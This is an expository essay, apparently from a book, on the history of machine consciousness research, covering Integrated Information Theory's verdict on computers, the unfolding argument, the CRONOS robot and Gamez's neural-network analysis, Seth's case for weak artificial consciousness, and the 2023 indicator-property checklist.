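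Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain or a modern processor, because the number of ways to divide a system into groups grows faster than exponentially with its size. Ten units can already be divided in 115,975 ways. In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) could handle networks of up to 18 units with an exact method. Anyone who uses IIT to judge a real computer therefore has to argue from the computer's general design.

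### The verdict on computers

Tononi and Koch made that argument in *Consciousness*, a 2014 preprint that became a journal article the next year. They still thought neural correlates were useful for people, but wrote in the preprint that correlates found in healthy adults "certainly" do not apply to machines (Tononi and Koch, 2014). Koch's earlier program could not settle whether a computer was conscious, so they turned to the theory. In the published version, they concluded that digital computers "would experience next to nothing", even if the machines behaved exactly as people do and ran faithful simulations of the human brain (Tononi and Koch, 2015).

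The 2014 preprint *Consciousness* sets out their two reasons separately. One was that a simulated brain is virtual. A computer that simulates a giant star does not bend space-time around itself, and they thought a simulated brain would lack consciousness in the same way. A functionalist will object that consciousness is more like addition than gravity. Kanai and Ma (2026) make this objection in a more useful form in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They accept that some simulations would lack consciousness, but argue that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to identify a relevant structure in the brain that the simulation does not reproduce.

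Tononi and Koch's other reason meets that demand. The computer that runs the simulation is as real as a brain, so one can ask how much integrated information it has. They suspected that it would break down into many tiny complexes with very low Φ, because each element in a digital circuit connects to only a few others. These complexes would exist on the timescale of the computer's clock and would have nothing to do with the simulated brain.

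In 2008, Koch and Tononi doubted that copying a brain in software would work in the foreseeable future. By 2014, they thought that even a perfect software copy would not be conscious. Koch stated this conclusion in the subtitle of his 2019 book, *The Feeling of Life Itself: Why Consciousness Is Widespread but Can't Be Computed*.

The change came partly from working out what the theory already implied. The camera example depended on how physical parts affect one another, and the 2008 article ranked a supercomputer below a person in consciousness. But the article also proposed that engineers judge a machine by its descriptions of pictures. Someone who believed that a machine could behave just like a conscious person and experience nothing would not have recommended such a test.

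### Simulating four units with 117

In 2014 it was only a suspicion that a computer would divide into small complexes. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Koch and Tononi, tested it in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024) with a calculation for a very small computer. Several of them explain the work in a later research proposal, *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025).

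They started with a target system of four connected units, P, Q, R and S, each of which is on or off. They designed a computer of 117 units to simulate it. Four of the computer's registers hold the target's current state, and others hold the program, a table giving the state that follows each possible state of the target. A multiplexer, a kind of selector switch, uses the current state to find the right entry in the table. A buffer holds that entry until the clock allows the four registers to change. The computer takes eight updates to simulate each step of the target correctly, and it can continue like this forever.

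Findlay and colleagues then analysed both systems in the same way. The four target units form a single complex, with a Φ of 391.25 according to Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. The computer as a whole has a φs of zero and breaks into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. P acts on Q directly in the target, but in the computer the register that stands for P acts on the multiplexer, which picks out a stored value for the register that stands for Q. The computer's units reproduce the target's sequence of states but not the pattern of influences that Φ measures.

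They also replaced the target with a different four-unit system, which follows Rule 110 and has a very different structure of causes and effects. The computer needed only a new program, and its own structure remained much the same fragmented collection as before. If IIT is correct, any experience a computer has depends very little on what it is calculating.

Neurons are made of smaller components, so single logic gates may be the wrong parts of a computer to examine. IIT allows for this by letting a group of parts count as one larger unit. Marshall and colleagues report that grouping the computer's gates does not change the result. A group must have integrated causes and effects to count as a unit, and the groups that qualify do not match the parts that matter to the simulation. The computer's signals also pass through bottlenecks, which prevent a large complex from forming.

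The calculation shows what follows from IIT but does not independently support the theory. A rival theorist can accept every number and still deny that Φ measures consciousness. The people involved also expected this outcome. The funder's project page, Tiny Blue Dot's *Estimate Integrated Information for Computer Architectures*, says the project is expected to show that conventional computers cannot support consciousness. That is not improper for what is essentially a proof, but nobody should count the result as a test the theory might have failed.

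A data centre is also far larger than a computer of 117 units. Marshall and colleagues argue that a larger computer of the same design would have the same bottlenecks, so size would not help. This is plausible for the standard von Neumann design but less certain for highly parallel chips, which would need their own analysis.

### Hardware that might differ

Marshall and colleagues say their verdict applies only to conventional computers. Their main example of a machine that might do better is the neuromorphic computer, whose physical circuits imitate neurons. Its many units work in parallel and influence one another directly, without passing everything through a central channel. Two such units that excite each other would form a real loop, like A and B above, whereas a conventional computer would only store numbers describing the loop.

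Marshall and colleagues propose to model a neuromorphic computer, program it to behave like a small target system, and compare the two structures. The computer might have hardly any integrated information. It might have a lot, but in a pattern unrelated to the system it was imitating, in which case IIT would imply that it was conscious of something quite different from what its behaviour suggested. Or the patterns might match. The absence of bottlenecks makes a high Φ more likely but also makes Φ much harder to calculate, so the proposal includes plans for better approximations. They mention quantum computers as another possibility.

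This separates IIT from the view that only living things can be conscious. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), which defends IIT, a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as a person.

Supporters of the theory took their case to the builders in person in 2019, when Findlay and colleagues contributed an early version of the work to a Stanford symposium called "Towards Conscious AI Systems". The record of another contribution, *Consciousness and Conscious Machines* (Williams, 2019), lists Chella and Gamez among the editors of the proceedings. The builders had therefore included a paper arguing that no program on an ordinary computer would produce the consciousness some of them hoped for.

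### Evolving animats

While Tononi and Koch were arguing that simulations are not conscious, they also used simulated creatures in their research. With Edlund and colleagues, they co-wrote a 2011 study of "animats", artificial agents that evolve inside a computer. Each animat had a brain of twelve on-off units: six sensors, two units for movement and four internal units available for memory. The animats had to find their way through a maze of walls with doorways. A sensor indicated the direction of the next doorway, but only while the animat stood in one, so to navigate well it had to remember the signal after moving on.

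Edlund and colleagues let the animats evolve over thousands of generations and calculated several measures of complexity along the line of descent. Integrated information (Φ) rose as the animats got better at the maze. Simpler measures of how well an animat's movements fitted its sensations also rose, but Φ seemed to be a better indicator of performance when the task required memory. The researchers presented Φ as a measure of a control system's complexity and did not present the animats as conscious.

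Albantakis and colleagues (2014) repeated the exercise with a newer version of the theory in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*. Their animats had to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Albantakis and Tononi (2015) summarize the result in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*. Harder tasks, which required more memory, led to brains with higher Φ. Those brains outperformed feed-forward ones and ones made of separate modules, because an integrated network can fit more mechanisms into the same number of units and connections.

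This helped IIT's supporters explain why clever animals are the ones that appear to be conscious. That seems a strange coincidence if intelligence and consciousness can be separated as completely as they are in Findlay's computer. The animats suggest that evolution favours integrated brains because they need fewer parts to do the same work. An engineer with plenty of transistors does not face that pressure and can get the same behaviour from a design with almost no integration.

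The animats also illustrate the difference between simulating a system and physically building it. Edlund and colleagues calculated the Φ of twelve units that influence one another. Those units existed only as data in a conventional computer, so by Tononi and Koch's 2014 argument their Φ was virtual and no animat experienced anything. By the same argument, one of these brains built from twelve physical components would really have that Φ. For Tononi and Koch, the simulation that Tononi had recommended in 2001 remained a good way to study the theory, but it could not itself be conscious.

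### The unfolding argument

The feature of IIT that rules out computers also exposes it to its best-known criticism. Adrien Doerig, Michael Herzog and colleagues published the "unfolding argument" in 2019. It runs as follows:

1. Scientists find out about experiences from what subjects do, such as pressing a key or answering a question.
2. A feed-forward network can produce any behaviour that a network with loops can produce. To make one, an engineer "unfolds" the loops: where a unit would have affected itself a moment later, the engineer adds a fresh copy of the unit further down the line.
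3. According to IIT, the network with loops may be highly conscious, while the feed-forward network has a Φ of zero.
4. The two would therefore give the same reports in every experiment, although IIT implies that only one of them has any experiences to report.

The critics conclude that no experiment based on reports could confirm IIT's claims about loops. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) argues more generally that the process supposed to produce consciousness need not accompany any particular behaviour, so nobody can test the theory's predictions directly.

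IIT's supporters accept the second and third steps. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes the result as a consequence of the theory, and Koch had illustrated it in his 2014 slides with two small networks that gave the same outputs for the same inputs. The one with loops had a Φ of 0.79, and the feed-forward one had a Φ of zero. Koch concluded that an unconscious system can behave like a conscious one, while the critics concluded from much the same fact that evidence cannot test the theory.

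Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied in 2019, in a paper that *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) cites. The phrase "beyond functionalism/behaviorism" in their subtitle indicates their complaint that the critics had treated behaviour as the final test of experience, although whether it should be is part of the dispute. *What we are is more than what we do* likewise treats consciousness as a matter of "being" rather than "doing". People know that they are conscious from having experiences, not from watching their own behaviour.

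Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) argue in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* that introspection alone is not enough, because nobody can introspect on the unconscious half of a contrastive experiment. Someone who fails to see a word on a screen, for example, cannot tell what their brain did with it. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig later returned to the point in a preprint whose title, as cited in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), includes the claim that first-person experience "cannot rescue" theories like IIT.

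A more practical reply is to test the theory on people before extending it. Marshall and colleagues point to a clinical method in which doctors send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the electrical response is. The method reliably distinguishes waking from dreamless sleep and anaesthesia, and it grew out of Tononi's idea that consciousness needs both variety and integration. One of IIT's unusual predictions is that silent neurons should contribute to an experience if they are able to fire, but not if someone has prevented them from firing. An experimenter could try to check this in a human brain without needing an unfolded one.

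This reply works quite well for human brains but badly for computers. Marshall and colleagues admit that many newer theories also claim to explain why the clinical method works. In a sleeping brain, integration fails along with most of the functions that rival theories consider important, so the data cannot easily show which loss removes the experience. A computer could have all of those functions with almost no integration, so IIT's conclusion about computers depends on whether experience requires integration or only the functions. Evidence from people is least helpful on that question.

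The argument also poses some difficulty for functionalists. Hoel argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) that theories based on function have trouble with falsifiability too. Kanai and Ma, who defend a form of functionalism, concede that a definition based only on inputs and outputs would treat an unfolded network, or even a giant lookup table, as equivalent to a brain. They want a theory to include internal mechanisms, which researchers would identify by interfering with them. This brings them closer to IIT, although they still accept that a suitable program could be conscious.

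### What IIT implied for the builders' software

Most of the builders' machines ran on conventional computers, including IDA and the simulated parts of VisAw, CyberChild and the Darwin robots. If IIT is right, none of them had more than a trace of experience. No improvement to the software could have changed that, because simulating a broadcast, a self-model or a loop between thalamus and cortex leaves the computer's own causal structure the same. Tononi and Koch thus rejected strong artificial consciousness on ordinary hardware, but not weak artificial consciousness, since they continued to use simulations themselves. Their argument did little to undermine Franklin's claims, because he took no position on whether his agents had experiences.

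Tononi and Koch also rejected a whole class of machines without examining any builder's work. They could rule out IDA without knowing how its codelets worked. Edelman's colleagues, by contrast, had read the builders before criticizing them.

Shanahan (2015), one of the builders, responded in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, disputing the claim that a flawless simulation of a human brain on a digital computer must be unconscious. He used a familiar thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with digital devices that do the same job. The person goes on talking about sights and feelings exactly as before. On Tononi and Koch's view, the experiences must at some point fade or vanish while the person sincerely denies that anything has changed. Tononi and Koch can accept this, since they hold that behaviour is no guide in such a case, but they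 must then give up much of the trust in people's own reports on which consciousness science had been built.

A builder who accepted IIT would have had to design circuits instead of writing programs, and might have found this easy. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that a simple grid of identical logic gates could have an enormous Φ while doing nothing remotely intelligent. In his reply, Tononi defended the view that such a grid would be conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness*, therefore counts IIT among the more liberal theories of machine consciousness. He reads it as implying that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious and that engineers could easily design systems with as much consciousness as they liked. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Tononi and Koch's "next to nothing", unless a trace of consciousness in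 a few circuits counts as the system being conscious. The second follows from Tononi's view of the grid, provided that someone physically builds it.

Builders wanted machines that perceived, planned and imagined, and few were interested in making a conscious grid. Under IIT, they had no reason to expect that a machine that succeeded at any of these tasks would therefore have experience. Some of them were still interested in Φ, including Gamez, who calculated it for a simulated network that controlled a robot.

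## Holland's robot CRONOS and the Sussex consciousness researchers

The robot in Gamez's study, which had one eye and 41 muscles, was a software copy of CRONOS, a physical robot that Owen Holland and his team built at the University of Essex. At Banbury, Holland and Goodman had speculated that a robot's model of itself might be conscious. With CRONOS, Holland could pursue the idea in a body much closer to a human one.

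### The grant and the body

Holland received a grant of £493,290 from a fund that Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council had set up for unusually risky research. Industrial Robot's *Ground-breaking research to develop "conscious" robot* (2004) reports that only 13 of almost 700 applications succeeded. Holland warned at the start that the project might well fail. CRONOS stood for "Conscious Robot (Or Near Offer) System", according to the website of its successor, ECCEROBOT.

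Unlike the Banbury workshop, the grant also created a new partnership between a builder and a laboratory scientist. Tom Troscianko, who studied primate vision in the University of Bristol's psychology department, was to lead work on the parts of the robot's "brain" that handled vision. The researchers planned to put the robot in a complex environment, where it would have to imagine several actions before choosing one, and to search its "brain" for signs of consciousness as it did so.

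Gamez's doctoral thesis, *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines* (2008), describes the robot in detail. Holland's team built CRONOS with a life-size copy of the human skeleton, whereas most humanoid robots are conventional machines in a human outline. They moulded the bones by hand from a plastic that softens at 60 degrees. Each muscle was a length of elastic cord that a motor wound up or let out. They gave the robot a single eye in the middle of its face because this made visual processing much simpler, and because the few people who cannot combine the images from their two eyes still see well in other respects.

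If someone pushes down on the robot's arm, the elbow flexes, the shoulder moves and the spine bends. Much the same happens when the robot moves by itself or picks something up, so its controller needs a model of the body to predict these side effects and cancel them in advance. The body's awkwardness was useful to Holland, who wanted a robot that could not manage without a model of itself.

The psychologist Kenneth Craik had suggested in the 1940s that an organism could behave intelligently by carrying a small model of the world, and of its own possible actions, in its head. In *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* (2007), Holland proposed splitting this into two interacting models, one of the world and one of the agent. He linked the second to the work of Thomas Metzinger, one of the ASSC's founders. Metzinger thinks that people have a sense of self because the brain models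 the whole organism but cannot recognize the model as a model, and he calls such a model transparent. Holland argued that a robot's model of itself might be transparent too, and so "might offer a useful analogue of a conscious entity". This claim is more cautious than the project's publicity, since an analogue of a conscious entity need not be conscious.

The team built the robot's internal model, SIMNOS, with the kind of physics software that game designers use. SIMNOS reproduced the body's dimensions, masses and springs and could run in real time among 300 simulated objects. Gamez used SIMNOS instead of the physical robot because the connection between his software and the physical robot was not ready in time for his thesis.

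### A network that imagined where to look

Gamez built a network of 17,544 simulated neurons with 698,625 connections to move SIMNOS's eye. The neurons were "spiking", meaning they communicated in brief pulses, as real ones do. During training, the network learned which eye movements brought a red or a blue cube into view. Its "emotion" layer responded favourably to red.

When a blue cube appeared, an inhibition layer cut the network off from its visual input and stopped it from moving the eye. The network then tried out eye positions at random, and each position activated the colour the network had learned to expect there. If that colour was red, the emotion layer switched off the inhibition and the eye moved. In one recording, the network "imagined" blue, then red, and was looking at a red object about half a simulated second after the blue one had appeared, though the process often took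 more than five seconds.

Gamez doubted that the network did better than a simple reflex that jerked the eye away from blue in a random direction, except when there were many blue objects around. While the network selected a movement, the eye stayed pointed at the object to be avoided, which would have been disastrous if that object had been the sun. But the network didn't have to perform well for his purpose, which was to find out what several theories would imply about a network whose every neuron he could inspect.

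### Three theories, three different answers

Gamez used theories by Tononi, Metzinger and Aleksander, partly because he thought experiments could test them. He distinguished two kinds of possible correlate of consciousness. Some make no difference to behaviour, such as whether a brain consists of neurons or of chips that do exactly the same job, and he argued that experiments could never establish whether these matter. Others affect behaviour, so experimenters can check whether they go with consciousness. He thought the correlates in all three theories were of this second kind. Doerig and colleagues' unfolding argument of 2019 implies that Tononi's correlate, integrated information, is of the first kind, because a network without any could produce the same behaviour.

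Gamez first had to find out which neurons represented anything. He injected random activity into the layers that handled vision and movement and measured how much information the other neurons shared with it. He then had to find the group of neurons with the highest Φ, using the method that Tononi and Olaf Sporns had published in 2003. A complete search would have meant dividing every possible subset of the network in every possible way. Gamez estimated that this would take his computers about 10 to the power of 9,000 years. Tononi and Sporns had said that the full method was practical for only about two dozen elements.

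He therefore started from single neurons and added connected ones, keeping them if Φ rose and dropping them if it fell, and he checked only some of the possible divisions of each group. Even so, one layer of 25 neurons took three and a half days, because every group he started there kept growing until it reached his limit of 150 neurons. When he tried the shortcut on Tononi and Sporns's small examples, it found the group with the highest Φ for each neuron, but it also produced some false groups with lower values.

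Finally, he turned each theory into a rule for deciding whether a firing neuron was part of the network's consciousness. The table gives the results for the recording in which the network avoided the blue cube.

| Theory | Gamez's rule | Conscious part of the network | How the network chose where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tononi | The neuron belongs to the group with the highest Φ | Some neurons in the emotion and inhibition layers | Unconsciously |
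| Aleksander | The neuron shares information with both vision and eye position | The layers linking eye movements to red and blue | Unconsciously, though it then carried out the movement consciously |
| Metzinger | The neuron's highest-Φ group includes a layer with connections that loop back on themselves | Almost all the active neurons | Consciously |

The first two answers do not overlap. The group with the highest Φ had 91 neurons and a Φ of 103, but none of its active neurons represented anything during the recording. According to Tononi's theory, the network would therefore have been conscious, but not of anything. According to Aleksander's, it would have experienced red and blue as part of a world outside itself, but could not have told whether it was seeing or imagining them.

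The disagreement comes partly from how Gamez translated the theories. Metzinger lists eleven constraints on conscious experience. Gamez's rule covers two of them and uses Φ to measure one, so it depends on Tononi's method. Gamez found it arbitrary to call a single group conscious when several overlapping ones had nearly the same Φ. Metzinger or Tononi might have written different rules, and theirs would have been useful because a vague theory is hard to refute.

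The experiment could not show which answer was right. The network could not report an experience, and its reports would have proved little anyway. The amounts were also uninterpretable because nobody had measured Φ in a waking human brain, so a value of 103 might have indicated a great deal of consciousness or practically none. Gamez nevertheless wrote that he could reasonably claim to have given SIMNOS "an extremely limited form of consciousness". That follows only if at least one of the theories is true of simulated neurons, and Tononi later argued that his is not. Gamez did establish that theories which sound compatible in general terms can have conflicting implications for nearly every neuron in a particular system.

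Gamez, a doctoral student in computer science, did this work, not the three theorists. Of the three, Aleksander responded most directly, because he examined the thesis. He and Gamez later used Tononi's approach in further experiments with artificial networks, in *Iconic Training and Effective Information*. Tononi's group had helped indirectly by putting its code and test networks online, which Gamez adapted. The thesis's acknowledgements mention neither Tononi nor Metzinger, and the thesis cannot show how either reacted to it afterwards.

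### What neuroscientists said when the project ended

*I think, therefore…* (Evans-Pughe, 2009), an article in an engineering magazine, reported that the project officially finished in 2007 without a conspicuously conscious machine. Holland said the team had spent most of the time building the robot, its internal model and the means of connecting them. They had hoped to let the system run freely and see what it preferred to do, but they only reached that stage a year after the official end. The European Union then gave Holland €3 million for ECCEROBOT, where he planned to focus on controlling movement and return to consciousness afterwards. The robot's body was the unexpected success, and engineers in Munich were already copying it.

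Evans-Pughe also asked two leading neuroscientists about conscious machines. Geraint Rees, who had chaired the program committee at the ASSC's Oxford meeting, called it "deeply difficult" to establish whether a robot had anything like consciousness. He pointed out that nobody thinks there is weather inside a computer that simulates the weather, and asked why a model of consciousness should be different, though he said he was not ruling it out. Wolf Singer, of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, suspected that a machine might become conscious only if people raised it in a society and culture like ours. Koch had imagined a similar robot childhood in 2004.

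Both men took the question seriously, but neither commented in the article on elastic muscles, self-models or Gamez's analysis. The best source for a consciousness scientist's opinion of CRONOS is Anil Seth, who worked at the University of Sussex.

### Builders and brain researchers at Sussex

Sussex had a machine consciousness group before CRONOS finished. In 2005 Ron Chrisley, Rob Clowes and Steve Torrance organized a symposium on the subject at the annual British AI convention. In their survey for the meeting, *Next-generation approaches to machine consciousness*, they hoped that research on consciousness could guide people trying to build conscious systems, and that the difficulties those people ran into would show where theories of consciousness were incomplete or wrong.

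They also defended the more ambitious aim of building a machine with experiences. At Banbury, people could always imagine the same machine without consciousness. Chrisley and colleagues suggested that this might reflect an immature concept of consciousness, and that working with sophisticated machines could change the concept until the same machine without consciousness no longer made sense. But people's concepts can also change because they have grown used to a machine, so such a change would not by itself show that the machine felt anything.

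Two years later the three edited an issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on machine consciousness, which included Holland's paper on CRONOS. In the same issue, *Assessing Artificial Consciousness*, by Aleksander, Awret and colleagues, reviewed a rival collection of papers edited by Antonio Chella and Riccardo Manzotti.

By 2008 Seth, who had worked on Edelman's robots in San Diego, was in Sussex's informatics department. That year he and Clowes wrote a paper, one of the few that a consciousness scientist co-wrote with an organizer of the machine consciousness meetings. Holland later moved to Sussex, according to his university profile (University of Sussex, *Owen Holland*). So did Gamez, who again compared Aleksander's and Tononi's theories in a 2014 paper. In *Human and Machine Consciousness* (2018), Gamez thanks Seth for supporting his fellowship application and the university's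 Sackler Centre for Consciousness Science for giving him a place to work.

Working at the same university is weak evidence of collaboration, since people can share a building for years without working together. The joint paper and Seth's support for Gamez are better evidence, because in both cases a consciousness scientist committed some time or reputation to someone from the builders' field.

### Seth's case for the weak kind

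In *Axioms, properties and criteria*, Clowes and Seth argued that researchers should use artificial consciousness to develop theories, rather than try to build a conscious artefact from axioms. They were presumably criticising Aleksander, whose five conditions for being conscious were known as axioms. Only three years earlier, Clowes had worked with Chrisley and others on the survey in which they reported that many builders found those axioms helpful.

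Seth made the argument at greater length in *The strength of weak artificial consciousness* (2009), advising the builders in their own journal, the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*. He used a distinction that builders had already drawn between simulating consciousness (weak) and producing it (strong). Chrisley and colleagues credited Torrance with adapting Searle's weak and strong AI to consciousness, and Seth cited Holland's introduction to the 2003 journal issue when he drew the distinction elsewhere.

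Seth did not think the strong kind impossible in principle, but he thought that nobody had yet given a credible example of it and that it was less likely to help anyone understand brains. One reason is that the reasoning can be circular. A builder who says that a machine has experiences relies on the theory behind its design. If the builder then studies the machine to find out what produces experience, the builder is assuming the theory under investigation. Gamez's network illustrates the problem, because the only grounds for calling any of its neurons conscious were the theories he had applied.

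His other reason was that people who regard a model as a real instance of consciousness can put off comparing it with data indefinitely, because they believe they already have a conscious system to study. Someone who regards it only as a model has to ask whether human or animal brains work the same way.

Seth thought models could do more than imitate, because they could help turn correlations into explanations. Finding that a certain kind of brain activity always accompanies experience does not explain why it is that activity and not some other. In *Explanatory Correlates of Consciousness*, Seth (2009) proposed starting from general features of experience, such as having a point of view, and looking for neural processes that would account for them. Researchers could build a proposed process into a program or robot, which would not need to be conscious, to see whether the process had the right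 properties, and then look for it in brains.

In one of Seth's examples, a simulation by Shanahan, a builder, helped him choose between two measures for studying real brains. Like Tononi, Seth wanted to measure how far the parts of a network work together while remaining distinct. He had devised a measure called causal density, the proportion of connections through which one part's past activity helps to predict what another will do next. In 2008 Shanahan built a network of spiking neurons in loosely connected clusters and gradually strengthened the links between them. Causal density peaked at an intermediate strength, when the clusters were active and partly coordinated. An older measure, which Tononi had helped develop, began to rise only when the clusters started to fire in step, and by then causal density was falling. Seth's explanation was that the older measure misses influences that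 take time to act.

CRONOS appears in the same paper, with a photograph for which Seth thanks Holland. Seth presents the robot as a way to study how a point of view could come from a model of one's own body, and he values its realistic anatomy. But he also discusses a four-legged robot by Josh Bongard and colleagues that modeled its own shape and revised the model after losing a leg. He takes this as proof that a self-model need not be conscious. If Seth was right, Holland needed to explain what else CRONOS's model would have to include to be conscious.

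Seth, who knew the work, also wanted researchers to express such models in terms of neural mechanisms instead of physics software such as SIMNOS. A neural version might make predictions about the brain. It could also address experiments that combine virtual reality with touch to make people feel that they are outside their bodies.

Seth's advice suited builders who wanted to explain human consciousness, but it offered much less to someone like Aleksander, who also hoped that conscious machines would be more capable. Seth conceded that researchers who kept improving their models to answer objections might eventually build something that people would reasonably call conscious. He did not know whether such a system could run on a computer or would have to be made of neurons or some other special material.

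### Does consciousness depend on life?

Seth was already considering why the material might matter. In *Explanatory Correlates of Consciousness* he observed that organisms "care" whether their bodies survive, and that this concern may be present in their moods and emotions. A satisfactory theory of consciousness might therefore have to start from metabolism and how a body keeps its internal state stable. He also noted that biologists who implant synthetic genetic material in cells regard the resulting organisms as alive, not as models of life.

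By 2025 Seth had developed this into the view, defended in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. The blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* calls it probably the most developed case of its kind. The blogger had previously thought such views important but poorly motivated.

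Gamez had also stopped believing that computation could be enough for consciousness, but for a different reason. He argued that whether a physical process counts as a computation depends on how people choose to use it, so consciousness must be linked to physical patterns in particular materials. He did not require those materials to be alive.

Seth's view conflicts with the thought experiment Shanahan had used against Tononi and Koch, in which surgeons replace neurons one by one with devices that do the same job. Seth denies that a perfect silicon substitute is possible. According to the encyclopedia article *Artificial consciousness*, he argues that some neurons are active partly to clear away their own metabolic waste, so a perfect substitute would also need a metabolism, and silicon is unsuitable for making one.

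A functionalist can reply that the substitute does not have to be perfect, as long as it sends the signals the neuron would have sent, at the same times, including any caused by the neuron's waste. An engineer might be able to calculate the waste's effect without giving the device any waste to clear. The neighbouring neurons would then receive the same signals they would have received from the neuron, and the person would go on describing the same experiences. Metabolism would matter to consciousness only as an electrical supply matters to a television, a comparison Crick and Koch made in 1990 about the brain's activating system.

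Seth could answer that the person's descriptions would no longer be reliable. But being alive would then be, in Gamez's classification, a correlate that makes no difference to behaviour, and no experiment based on reports could confirm that it mattered. Or he could argue that the calculation is impossible in practice, because a living cell's chemistry affects its signals in too many ways to reproduce. Neuroscientists can investigate that. If he were right, neurons would be extremely hard to replace, but neuroscientists would still need a further argument that experience depends on life.

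## Neuroscientists assess machines themselves, 2017 to 2026

Holland's team built a robot and then looked for signs of consciousness in it. Over the past decade, consciousness scientists have mostly assessed machines that other people built for other purposes, such as translating text, playing Go or holding a conversation. Dehaene, who had shared a session with Franklin at Banbury, provided an early and prominent example.

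### The driver and the fuel light

Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017), in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?*, compared a driver who notices the fuel light with the car itself. The driver can think about the problem, mention it and look for a petrol station. The car only turns on the light, and it drives past stations on its own GPS map because its parts do not share the information.

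They argued that the word "consciousness" covers two kinds of computation that the driver performs and the car does not. One is global availability, the broadcast described in workspace theory. The other is self-monitoring, in which the brain represents its own workings, such as how confident it is or whether it has just made a mistake. People can have either without the other. Typists slow down after errors they haven't consciously noticed, which is self-monitoring without global availability. A memory can also come to mind without an accurate sense of how reliable it is.

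Dehaene and colleagues classed all other processing as unconscious, including much that looks intelligent. In one experiment, researchers flashed a face for 50 milliseconds between other images that kept people from consciously seeing it, then showed a second face clearly. People recognized the second face faster if it belonged to the same person, even when the two views were completely different.

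The AI systems of 2017 were good at tasks like this, so Dehaene and colleagues concluded that those systems mostly did what human brains do unconsciously and were not on the verge of consciousness. The experiments are good evidence that people can do such tasks without consciousness. The conclusion that a machine doing them is unconscious also depends on the view that consciousness consists of the two computations.

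Dehaene and colleagues found partial exceptions. The AI system PathNet learned which route through its many specialized networks suited a given task. Some robots monitored their own progress and practised whatever they were learning most from. To make a car aware of its fuel light, an engineer would have to share the warning with all the car's parts. The car would also need an up-to-date image of itself, including its location, its fuel consumption and how likely each of its programs was to succeed.

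They wrote that a machine with both abilities "would behave as if it were conscious". They left open whether it would feel anything, but noted that people with blindsight lack both abilities for the stimuli they do not experience.

### Block, Koch and others object

*Science* printed two letters about the article in January 2018. Carter, Hohwy, van Boxtel and four colleagues (2018), including Block and Koch, wrote one of them. They thought the article had answered the wrong question. They wanted to know whether machines have experiences, and they considered neither ability necessary or sufficient for that.

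Carter and colleagues also argued that many AI systems already met the article's criteria, since they selected one representation, broadcast it widely and estimated their own confidence. Anyone who took these abilities as strong signs of consciousness would have to accept that some machines were already conscious. Carter and colleagues agreed that a theory of human consciousness had to come first, but pointed out that researchers had not agreed on one. They suggested asking what would count as a successful demonstration of artificial consciousness.

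In the other letter, Nicolas Spatola and Karolina Urbanska urged people to discuss the ethics and legal status of conscious robots before anyone built one.

Dehaene and colleagues replied that conscious states were "on the verge of becoming implementable in machines". This did not contradict their article, which had judged existing networks, because the reply was about what engineers might soon build. They also complained that by their critics' standard nobody could prove that other people are conscious.

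That comparison ignores the physical difference on which Block had based his argument about Commander Data. The evidence from patients is a better answer. When experience is impaired, as in blindsight or psychosis, aspects of both abilities are disrupted too. But those patients have human brains, so their losses cannot show that the two abilities would be enough for experience in a machine.

### From theories of the brain to a checklist

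In 2023, 19 researchers tried to assess machines in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* without first agreeing on a theory. The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long led the work. The others included Bengio, Kanai, the neuroscientist Liad Mudrik and Chris Frith, who had spoken at Banbury. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed the project to Butlin.

The group adopted computational functionalism as a working hypothesis. If consciousness depends only on performing the right computations, a theory about which computations matter in human brains also applies to computers. IIT is incompatible with this hypothesis, so they left it out. They extracted 14 "indicator properties" from the remaining theories, which rest largely on experiments with people and animals. A system with more of these properties is a better candidate for consciousness, though the group did not claim any one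 was necessary.

| Source | What to look for in a machine |
|---|---|
| Recurrent processing theory (2) | Input processing that applies the same operations repeatedly; organized, integrated representations of a scene |
| Global workspace theory (4) | Specialized modules working in parallel; a workspace of limited capacity; broadcast to all modules; attention that depends on the system's current state, so that it can call on modules in turn |
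| Higher-order theories (4) | Perception that can also arise from imagination or noise; monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise; beliefs and actions that follow this monitoring; a smooth "space" of perceptual qualities |
| Attention schema theory (1) | A predictive model of the system's own attention, which helps to control it |
| Predictive processing (1) | Input processing that predicts its inputs and corrects its errors |
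| Agency and embodiment (2) | Learning from feedback in order to pursue goals; a model of how the system's outputs change its inputs |

Turning a theory into an item on the list takes judgement. According to recurrent processing theory, vision is conscious only if signals return from higher visual areas to lower ones after a first sweep. In a brain, the returning signals pass through the same neurons again, but, as in the unfolding argument, a chain of layers that repeat the same operation can give the same result without a physical loop. Butlin, Long and colleagues had to decide whether the theory requires the loop or only the repetition. They chose repetition because standard artificial networks have no physical loops. Victor Lamme, who developed the theory and had signed the critical letter to *Science*, told them that the theory could be read this way.

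Lamme also suggested a biological reading, in which the returning signals matter because of their particular effects on neurons. The group set this aside because it would rule out consciousness in artificial systems. The checklist therefore contains versions of the theories that a machine could satisfy. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out what follows from functionalism, but a high score should not persuade someone who rejects functionalism, as Tononi does, that a machine is conscious.

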